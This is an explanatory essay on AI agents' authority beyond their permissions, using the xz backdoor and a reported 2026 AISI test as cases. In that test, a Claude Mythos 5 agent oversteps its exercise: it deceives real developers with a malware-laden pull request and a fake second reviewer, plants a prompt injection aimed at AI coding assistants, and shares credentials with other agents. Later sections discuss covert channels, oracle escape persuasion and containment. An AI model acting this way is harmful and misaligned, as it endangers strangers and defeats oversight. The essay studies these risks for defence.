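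| Never reached | None on any server | Nobody | Any command on ordinary servers with the modified sshd |

The last two rows add the most authority and no permission. Debian put 5.6.0 into its unstable version two days after the release and into its testing version eight days after that, as it would have done for any project. From 27 February, Jia Tan also emailed Richard Jones of Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, to ask about updating Fedora 40. On 25 March, Hans Jansen returned and asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later. After the disclosure, Jones wrote that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names.

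Jia Tan could also have lost that authority without losing any permissions. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it, and mentions a suggestion that news of it made the attacker hurry.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, was running small speed tests on a Debian machine when he noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time, as Tweakers' *5 vragen over de malware in compressietool xz* recounts. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8 because the hidden code was searching through sshd's memory. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. He traced both problems to xz, warned Debian on 28 March,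 and published his findings the next day.

Much of this was luck. Red Hat's distributions had been showing the Valgrind errors since 4 March, and Jia Tan had responded by announcing a fix and releasing 5.6.1 with altered hidden files. Professionals had seen a symptom, but the maintainer, whose job was to explain it, had given them a plausible explanation. The backdoor also checked for some debugging tools and stayed inactive if it found them. If its search through memory had been faster, Freund might not have noticed anything.

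Other parts of the discovery depended less on chance. Distributions try new software in test versions first, and the backdoor had not reached the stable versions that most servers run 33 days after the first bad release. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* states that no version of its commercial system was affected. Freund could also compare the tarball with the public repository, which outsiders cannot do with a closed product. On 2 April, US officials recorded no known exploitation, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024).

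The case is a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because people learn only of those that somebody notices. In a reply to Freund's message, Gunn (2024) wrote that it would not be surprising if other common tools were already compromised, without a slowdown to reveal it. Two weeks later, two open-source foundations warned that JavaScript projects had faced similar approaches from strangers who wanted to become maintainers.

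### What has changed, and what it would have stopped

Collin reviewed almost three years of changes and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. Eight of Jia Tan's commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious. Przymus and Durieux list the wider responses up to early 2025, and those that remove a technical route for an attack look the most useful for preventing another one. The systemd project reduced the libraries it loads, and the OpenSSH developers were looking for ways to make the distributions' modification unnecessary. Either change would have kept liblzma out of sshd, but the malicious code would still have been in liblzma, which many other programs load.

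On the day Freund reported the backdoor, Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository. Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change. Such a build would have omitted the altered script, leaving the hidden program inactive in the test files. An attacker with Jia Tan's rights could put the script in the repository instead, but then anyone following the project might see it. New tools also help people check that what a distribution builds matches a project's published source.

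The human measures are less convincing. xz Utils has gained a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor who also works on Gentoo, but Jia Tan was a second maintainer too. A second person makes releases safer only if both have to check each one, and even then they may miss something. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan introduced a typo that disabled a security feature in the xz program. Collin is recorded as having committed the change, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error.

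*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each piece of software, that a sandbox test its behaviour, and that a public log record every signature. The log would have correctly recorded that an authorised maintainer had signed the release. The backdoor would have done nothing in the sandbox unless the sandbox resembled a real Debian or Fedora build, and then a real sshd.

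*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) also proposes looking for suspicious contributors by combining signs from the code with signs from the community, such as pressure on a maintainer. But Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan's behaviour was often indistinguishable from that of a skilled enthusiast. A tool sensitive enough to flag Jia Tan would probably also flag many of the volunteers that small projects depend on.

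### What an AI agent would change

The clearest difference is the effort required. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, apparently made with the help of automatic tools, and language models can now do such work easily. Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make false credibility easier to build. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person, but this depends on contributors admitting that they used one.

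An attacker who spends less on each attempt can make more of them. As with the agent that messaged 500 people, many attempts can make a success likely even when each has a small chance. At 5% per project, 50 independent attempts to gain release rights would have a 92% chance of at least one success. But one discovery would alert other projects. After Freund's message, 322 people became active in xz Utils, compared with 19 in the months before, and many developers began looking for the same pattern elsewhere. Once somebody had found one agent, others that shared its model and writing style would be easier to find.

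Patience is less clearly an advantage for an AI agent. A program doesn't get bored, but the xz campaign lasted 29 months, longer than AI developers usually go before replacing their leading model. The operator would have to keep paying and transfer the accounts, notes and goal from one model to the next. An agent acting without an operator would have to arrange all of that itself.

An agent could not make Collin, the maintainer, go faster. He answered messages when he had time, and his trust grew at that pace. Jia Tan waited 14 months for the right to change the repository and about 14 more before using it maliciously. An agent could send Collin a hundred good patches in a week, but that would be more likely to make him suspicious than to make him hand over the project.

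An agent wouldn't need a face or a legal identity either, because Jia Tan didn't. Open-source projects judge strangers mainly by their work, and a project that bans AI contributors can only refuse those it recognises as AI. AI agents invented identities when they attempted something similar in July 2026.

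## The July 2026 attempt to place malicious code in an open-source project

In July 2026, an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Nobody had asked it to attack the project, which it chose by mistake during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what new AI models can do. The agent played both a helpful contributor and an apparently unconnected supporter, roles similar to those in the xz attack. In that attack, Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before using its releases to spread a backdoor. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that published a malicious package on PyPI during a different test.

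### 122 runs of an exercise

AISI tests AI agents' hacking skills on cyber ranges, simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran one such test 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access because a human attacker would have it and because they needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, as it usually does to find out the most a model can do. The public cannot access the models in this configuration.

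AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and reached the live internet. They came from ten of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against reading the counts of 17 and 2 as rates, because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Comparing runs is a little better than comparing actions, since one agent took most of the 17 actions. But some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them, so the nine runs were not independent.

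GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were also milder. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it opened accounts with six companies whose services give computers internet names or make private computers reachable from outside, and it used such services to expose its attack tools to the internet. Its target was still a machine in the range, and the attack failed. Mythos 5 exposed its tools in the same way in four runs.

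### Two strangers

In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a developer's repository whose name matched a word from the range's fictional theme. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain appeared in the agent's DNS cache, a record of recently looked-up internet names. Neither developer had any connection to AISI.

The agent concluded that a machine inside the range used software that a developer maintained. It planned to add a backdoor to the software, wait for the machine to update itself, and then take control of the machine. But the software had no connection with the range, so the plan could have harmed the developer and the software's users without helping the agent get the data.

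The agent then researched both developers. It confirmed that one email address was in use and worked out from the project's history when its target was likely to be online.

### A bug fix, a reviewer and five file transfers

The agent opened a pull request that fixed a real bug and also contained code for installing malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have reached anyone working on the project and, through the release process, anyone who later downloaded the installers.

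The agent used a second account to pose as a user of the software and say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. The agent also sent the developers five file transfers under invented names. Two contained harmful code, and it used the other three to try to persuade a real person to merge the pull request.

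The agent also placed a prompt injection in a GitHub issue, a page for reporting bugs. The injection targeted AI coding assistants and named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. If a maintainer's assistant had read the issue and obeyed, it would have become a confused deputy, using the maintainer's permissions on the agent's behalf.

In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that agents taking the same test could use the account. It later left instructions for coordinating. Other agents found and used the material. AISI ran its agents separately, but they could all read a public website, much as OpenAI's agents could all read one package store.

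| Step | Permission used | Authority sought |
|---|---|---|
| Research the developers | Reading public pages | Knowing whom to approach and when |
| Propose the code change | A GitHub account, open to anyone | Running code on the computers of developers and users |
| Vouch for the change | A second GitHub account | The maintainer's right to merge |
| Send files to the developers | A public file-transfer service | The developers' right to run programs on their own computers |
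| Post instructions for AI assistants | Writing in a GitHub issue | The rights of any assistant that obeyed |
| Publish account details | Posting on a public site | Work by agents in other runs |

AISI provided the internet connection, and the agents got everything else by signing up for services or using what was open to the public. GitHub has confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. The agents therefore had permission in Karp's sense (a working right of access) but not in Nicol's (what the rules allow).

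### Nothing left the sandbox

AISI itself had opened the connection to the outside world, and no agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended.

It had done this partly so that agents could download tools. But programmers also use GitHub to write to one another, so a connection that allows downloading will usually allow writing too. An administrator who entered only "read" for the internet in an access matrix would have missed almost every step in the table. If the administrator also entered "write", Bishop and Snyder's mirrored post rule would add an arrow from the agent to everyone who reads a page the agent can write to, including developers, strangers and AI assistants.

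The arrangement-only bound on these agents had therefore always included a large part of the online public. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as their developers intend) did not need to be told to keep away from real people, so in effect it was relying on an assumption about how the agents would behave.

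### What stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, names the project as myNetwork. The agent denied the accusation and used its second account to try to discredit him. It replaced the harmful code with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. It went through three versions as people on the page kept objecting, and it considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request without merging it.

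AISI discovered the attack separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. One member of the public opened the suspicious code, but in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Still, AISI thinks harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Demir had no duty to look at the change. The maintainer also seems to have worked alone, with no second reviewer to catch mistakes, and often merged their own changes within about a minute of proposing them.

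The attack was less dangerous than the xz attack for two reasons. The project's releases had only a few downloads each, so a backdoor would probably have reached few people. The agent's accounts were also new, and the maintainer had little reason to trust them after 34 hours, whereas Jia Tan had built trust over many months.

It is hard to believe that this incident was a stunt to show off a developer's product, because AISI has no model to sell, the pull request was public, and Demir objected to it before he could have known who was behind it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected recent AI incidents of being such stunts.

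### A hard task and few instructions

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, including deception, which nobody had told it to use. AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled filters, the open internet access and the lack of instructions about what the agents must not do online.

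A mistake in AISI's prompt also made the task harder, and in several runs it led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. A company could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by checking that its agents' tasks are possible. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond the exercise.

### What the model took to be real

The agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In August, AISI said that the evidence about what the agent had understood was mixed. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent thought it "more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". This belief is consistent with thinking that the developers were invented, since the designers of an exercise could open fake accounts on the real GitHub.

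On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the run from points just before important events. This time another program simulated the replies to the agent's tool calls, so nothing could reach the internet.

They also changed what the agent knew by editing its notes. During long tasks, the software around an agent periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the agent continues from that. In the original run, the summary described real people as simulated. The agent's early guess could therefore come back to it later as an established fact, much as a false belief about the scorer spread among OpenAI's agents through their message board.

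Järviniemi and colleagues removed this wording and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often continued the attack anyway, including in cases where it said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person.

When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he or she was not. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, including these:

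| What the model pointed to | Why it proves nothing |
|---|---|
| The project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | The model found it by searching for that theme |
| Every other way into the network seems blocked | This assumes that the maintainer is one of the intended ways in |
| A real exercise would never involve attacking a stranger | This also assumes that attacking the maintainer is part of the exercise |
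| The dates are in 2026 | It was 2026 |

The fourth argument is the most troubling because the agent takes the rule against attacking strangers as evidence that the target is not a stranger. An agent that reasons this way can know the rule, agree with it and still break it. Stating the rule more clearly might not help much. In a few replays, Mythos 5 continued even after its summary included an instruction not to attack, though an instruction from the user might have had more effect.

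All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish a task. They describe their evidence for this cause as indirect because they did not have the details of Anthropic's training. They also relied heavily on the models' written accounts of their reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the models' behaviour. Their experiments covered only cybersecurity exercises, so they can't show how Mythos 5 would treat a maintainer during ordinary office work.

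AISI and Anthropic shared their October findings and published separate analyses, although Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, calls the findings a joint review. Neither organization is disinterested, because AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model. AISI has arranged for METR to conduct an independent review and was sharing the transcripts with METR in October.

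### The changes at AISI

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and a review of how it designs its tests, including whether an agent can solve each task in the intended way. By August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing, although some work remained.

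AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. In its October post on the follow-up, AISI (2026) also says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Finer network controls can meet that standard only if they distinguish downloading from posting. A list of approved sites that included GitHub would still let an agent message any maintainer there. Even a site meant only for downloads may let agents exchange messages, as OpenAI found when its agents wrote to one another in directory names.

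AISI could cut the connection and copy the necessary tools into the range beforehand, but it wants to keep the tests realistic. The replays, which had no internet access, illustrate the drawback of cutting it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected too often that its surroundings were fake, which made it hard to tell how it would act in a real network.

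## How far an agent's authority can be bounded

Most ways of limiting an agent's authority make it less useful, just as cutting the internet connection would have made AISI's tests less realistic. Before weighing them, it helps to separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- An agent's authority exceeds its permissions.
- Nobody can calculate an agent's authority.
- An agent's authority has no useful limit.

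The formal work supports the claim that authority exceeds permission. Bishop and Snyder's rules show how an agent with three permissions might affect a bank account and live servers.

An analyst cannot always calculate an agent's authority exactly, but often doesn't need to. Harrison and colleagues proved that, under some rules, no algorithm can always determine who could acquire a right. A graph of permissions also doesn't show whether Bob will pay a particular invoice. Miller and Shapiro point out that a conservative bound, such as one based only on the arrangement of permissions, either reliably rules out an authority or leaves the question open.

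No formal result supports the claim that an agent's authority has no useful limit. A correct bound can still be too loose to help. The bound on AISI's agents, for example, included a large part of the online public. But it was loose because AISI had connected the agents to the internet, and a different setup would have given a different bound.

### Removing the channel

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give confidential data to a program (a "service") and be sure that the service would not pass the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups.

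| Type of channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service creates a temporary file, and its owner checks whether the file exists | Agents leave messages in the directory names of a package store |
| Legitimate | The service encodes data in the bill it sends | The agent words its invoice summary to influence Bob |
| Covert | The service varies how hard it works the computer, and another program observes the effect | The agent varies how long it takes to reply |

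One of his storage leaks works even if the service has no permission to write anything. Some systems stop anyone from writing to a file while someone else is reading it. The service can send its owner one bit by either opening a file for reading or leaving it closed, because the owner can try to open the same file for writing and see whether the attempt fails. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the service can pass its owner any amount of data.

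Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He thought this impractical because even input and output involve the operating system. A looser rule allows calls to other programs that are trusted or also confined. The customer has to determine everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill in advance from the vendor's published specifications, as companies do with purchase orders.

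Closing the covert channels may require slowing the program down or making the computer do pointless work. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that this carried an unreasonable performance penalty, while the other channels could be closed with little penalty. Lampson suggested the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its size. For instance, restricting the form of the bill could limit the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

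Lampson wanted to keep data secret, whereas the company wants to limit its agent's influence, so the channel that matters most to the company is the legitimate one, the summary that Bob reads. The company could easily remove the summary, but then nobody would benefit from the agent's reading of the invoices.

### Twenty answers a day

The company could instead let the agent choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose it asks the agent 20 times a day whether an invoice looks genuine, and the agent can answer only yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the agent sends at most 20 bits a day.

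In the debating experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply. At six characters per word and eight bits per character, a reply is about 14,000 bits, and the agent would need nearly two years to send it. The agent therefore can't tell Bob a story about an overdue payment or threaten to complain to his manager.

The figure of 20 bits holds only if the company controls the form and timing of the answers. If the agent may leave questions blank, each answer has three possible values and the total rises to about 32 bits. If it can also choose the second within a minute at which it sends each answer, the timing can carry another 118 bits. The company can prevent both by treating a blank as a no and releasing all 20 answers together in a fixed order.

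Twenty bits are also enough to leak some secrets. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and a six-digit PIN has only a million possible values. An agent that had seen a PIN could therefore reveal it in one day's answers to anyone who saw them and knew how they encoded the PIN.

The limit on information also doesn't limit what each answer can cause. If Bob pays whenever the answer is yes, the most that a day's answers can cost the company is the sum of the invoices it asked about, where $a_i$ is the amount of invoice $i$:

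$$L_{\max} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} a_i$$

If an agent can only answer yes or no to each of 20 invoices for 2,000 dollars, it can pay out at most 40,000 dollars. If one of the invoices is for 1.9 million dollars, a single yes can move almost everything in the account. The limit therefore depends on who chooses the questions, and strangers choose them if every invoice that arrives by mail becomes a question.

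The agent also becomes less useful, because it can no longer explain why an invoice looks odd or warn Bob about something nobody thought to ask about.

### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle is permitted only to show its answers to the people who ask, but its authority includes whatever its answers lead them to do.

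Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list ways an oracle might get its users to release it, including blackmail, bribery and pretended benevolence. They also mention informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle tried to persuade a person playing its supervisor to let it out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. These were games with nothing serious at stake, so they are weak evidence about real supervisors.

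Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest reward for escaping, and has at least one possible output that would let it escape. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers believe are safe. If the designers cannot check every answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

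Safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe, but the designers want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the combined message might be dangerous even though neither half is. One oracle could also build a dangerous message across its answers to several questions if its reward depended on all of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each reward to depend only on the next answer, and want the designers to settle that reward before running another oracle.

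A short answer can also be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names a share that will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. For this design, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, places no limit on the length of the answers but removes the reward for influencing readers. With a small probability, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. The reward is:

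$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

Here $I_E$ is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, $o$ is the answer and $F$ is the true value. The expected score $S$ is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its score is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

If an oracle is rewarded only when its answers stay hidden, those answers are predictions about a world in which nobody has read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, in an experiment where publishing a prediction raised the profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. The design also works only for questions whose answers an automated system can later check. It doesn't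 narrow the range of answers the oracle can give, so it gives no protection against a system that pursues something other than this reward.

### Limiting who reads the message

An agent that may write to only one employee cannot ask 500 employees in turn until one agrees to its request. But it also can't ask the warehouse whether a delivery arrived, so that employee has to ask.

Lampson's rule that any program called by a confined program must itself be trusted or confined also applies to people who read an agent's output. Bob is neither if he forwards the agent's summary to the reviewer. The company could instead send the summary to a junior clerk who has no payment rights and writes a separate note to Bob. The graph would still have a path from the agent to the account, so the arrangement-only bound would stay the same, but a misleading story would have to convince the clerk before it could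 reach Bob.

Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. The company could likewise start its agent each morning without its earlier notes, so that the agent couldn't use them to build up a campaign to influence Bob. But if the agent can read its old emails to Bob, it recovers much of what it lost. The company would have to hide those too, and the agent might then ask a supplier the same question twice.

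### Programs in between

Miller and Shapiro describe a way to confine a program without inspecting it. They compare it to buying a calculator from a maker the buyer didn't trust. Before wireless, the buyer could safely enter financial data because no wires came out of the box. In their software version, Max writes the calculator's code, and Cassie starts it with a factory program they both trust. The factory contains the code but no references to anything outside, so each new calculator can reach only what Cassie gives it. If Max offered the calculator on his own website, Cassie could not tell what else it was connected to.

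A company that runs a model on its own computers can start it with no connections and add them one at a time. If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, the company has to rely on the vendor to tell it what else the agent can reach.

Each connection can go through a small program whose behaviour somebody has checked. Miller and Shapiro call such programs access abstractions. One example is their caretaker, a forwarder that can be revoked. If the company gives its agent a caretaker for a supplier's ordering system, it can later end the agent's access through that caretaker by turning off forwarding.

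Revoking access this way doesn't change the agent's permissions, so an auditor who looked only at permissions would see no difference. The agent never had permission to use the ordering system directly, and it still has permission to use the forwarder.

Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that the simple version works only if the object behind the forwarder doesn't give its users direct access to itself. If the ordering system replied with a login link, for instance, the agent could keep using it after the company revoked the forwarder. To prevent this, the company would need a forwarder that checks replies as well as requests.

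Other access abstractions let only certain kinds of message through. Cassie's arrangement for Q and Bond passes only integers, and only from Q to Bond. This stops Q from handing Bond a capability, but Q could still try to persuade Bond, because a long enough integer can encode any text. To prevent that, Cassie would also have to limit the size of the integers.

ScopeGate and AgentCap apply the same idea to an AI agent's tool calls. Agents completed somewhat fewer tasks with AgentCap. Both programs work best when they can compare an account number or an amount with a list, and neither can detect whether a paragraph addressed to Bob is misleading.

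### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They consider a machine whose program $R$ receives the state of the world, $D$, as input, acts on the world according to its output, and can simulate any other program. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Their proof that nobody can always predict harm has four steps:

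1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when $T$ finishes, because $T$ itself runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone.
4. Harm could therefore tell whether any given program will finish. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

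In their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible. In the published version, they narrowed the claim to "total" containment and allowed for approximate checks, whose error rate could be made as small as one likes but never zero.

The *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts that paper's mathematics but points out that it concerns a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers need guarantees about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

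Techniques for verifying programs work only on restricted classes of programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Today's coding agents give some support to Alfonseca and colleagues, because much of an agent's job is running newly written code. But a sandbox can limit what code can access without anyone predicting what the code will do.

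One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver, shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. Among Turing machines with a given number of states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. The five-state case was still open when the paper came out, but an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

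Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem doesn't in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. He criticises how Alfonseca and colleagues use the theorem. They take it to mean that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of programs, and argue from this that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The four-step proof relies on Turing's result instead, so Fox's criticism applies more directly to the claims about other traits.

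The definition of containment is a more serious weakness in the argument. It requires a strategy that stops harmful actions and allows all others. Blocking everything, or permitting only a short list of answers, would prevent harm but fail the definition because it would also block harmless actions. The proof therefore rules out a perfect way of telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but a company that accepts some unnecessary refusals doesn't need one. The third step even relies on confinement, since it assumes that an isolated program cannot hurt anyone.

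### Limiting Bob

An agent is useful only if somebody acts on what it produces, but its authority can still be usefully limited. No one has a short rule for recognising an honest explanation, and a very persuasive agent might get an employee to do anything the employee is able to do. The employee's own authority limits what the agent can achieve through them, however, and the company can reduce that authority without judging anything the agent writes.

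Suppose 200 invoices arrive each month and a program can handle the 180 that match an order. For the other 20, the agent may write Bob an explanation of any length, but Bob's payment login now allows at most 20 payments a month for unmatched invoices, each of up to $1,000. If the agent deceived him every time, the company would lose up to $20,000 a month, whereas Bob could previously have paid out all $2 million in the account.

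This limit delays some legitimate payments. A genuine repair bill for 6,000 dollars has to wait until a colleague who hasn't read the agent's explanation phones the supplier. The limit also covers only payments through that login, so Bob can still act by phone or through colleagues who trust him. If the agent convinces him that the limit is holding up urgent repairs, he may ask the administrator to raise it.

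## Whether safety must rest on the agent's dispositions

The limit on Bob's login caps what a persuasive agent can cost the company, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to mislead him. That depends on the agent's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act across situations, as opposed to what it is able or allowed to do. The gap between permission and authority suggests an argument that safety has to rest on them:

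1. An agent is useful only if people act on what it tells them or computers run what it writes.
2. Permissions cannot bound the effects it has in these ways.
3. If permissions cannot bound those effects, only the agent's dispositions can keep them harmless.
4. The safety of a useful agent therefore depends on its dispositions.

People can conclude from this that permissions are not enough, so the company has to care about the agent's dispositions as well. They can also draw the stronger conclusion that permissions don't matter, so the company might as well give its agent every login and concentrate on choosing a well-behaved model.

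The argument supports only the weak conclusion. Permissions can bound the effects of a useful agent, as the limit on Bob's login does, but bounds loose enough to leave the agent useful also leave room for harm. That is a reason to want a well-behaved agent in addition to the bounds.

The third premise also leaves out the people and programs that can stop an agent. In the July attack on an open-source project, the agent had the access it needed and was disposed to continue, but a student who read the code and a maintainer who listened to him stopped it. Bob's caution matters in the same way, and so does a program that checks invoices against orders.

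### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. ("Capability" here means ability in general.) He described four kinds of capability control:

- **Boxing** restricts the channels through which the system can affect the world.
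- **Incentive methods** arrange its surroundings so that it gains by cooperating.
- **Stunting** limits its intelligence or the information it receives.
- **Tripwires** test for signs of danger and shut the system down if they appear.

Withholding permissions is mostly a form of boxing, and the monitors AISI added after July are close to tripwires. Motivation selection includes giving the system explicit rules, giving it modest goals, and having it work out what people would want on reflection.

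Bostrom thought capability control was at best a temporary and supplementary measure. Unless people meant to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they would eventually have to get its motives right. He was writing about a system far more intelligent than its keepers. The company's agent is a product that its maker will probably replace within a year or two, so temporary protection is worth a good deal. But his reasoning partly applies to the agent, because the company wants to use it and each use gives it a way to affect the outside world.

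A good disposition also requires more than good motives. Anthropic found no sign that Claude Mythos 5 had any goal beyond its assigned exercise when it published a malicious package on PyPI. Its recklessness and biased reasoning led it to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. Inspecting the model's goals would have revealed only the one its testers had given it.

### Readable code and test results

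The formal theory already relies on dispositions in a limited way, because a partially behavioural bound uses what is known about how some of the parties behave. In the company, those parties stand between the agent and the harm. Under the dispositions argument, the analyst would also treat the agent's behaviour as known.

Miller and Shapiro allow analysts to rely on a component's behaviour if they have good reason to think they understand it. A caretaker program qualifies because anyone can read its few lines of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can read them and conclude that the model will never mislead Bob. People can only run the model many times and count how often it does.

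Counting how often the agent misleads Bob in testing gives a rate, but it doesn't limit what the agent could do, just as a count didn't limit what Bob could do. If the agent never misled Bob in testing, the analyst would know only that it hadn't happened yet. But a company can copy an agent and test it thousands of times, which it can't do with Bob.

### Replaying the PyPI run

Anthropic did something like this after the PyPI incident. It restarted the recorded run from chosen points, changed what the model saw, and counted how often the model then took the harmful step.

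One change added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. At the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, this raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When one line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

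Reminders worked best when they were recent. Anthropic inserted an instruction to deal only with the systems named in the task, and the model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the instruction came last, 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". If it holds for ordinary work, a company that states its rules only once, at the start of a long task, should expect the model to follow them less reliably as the task goes on.

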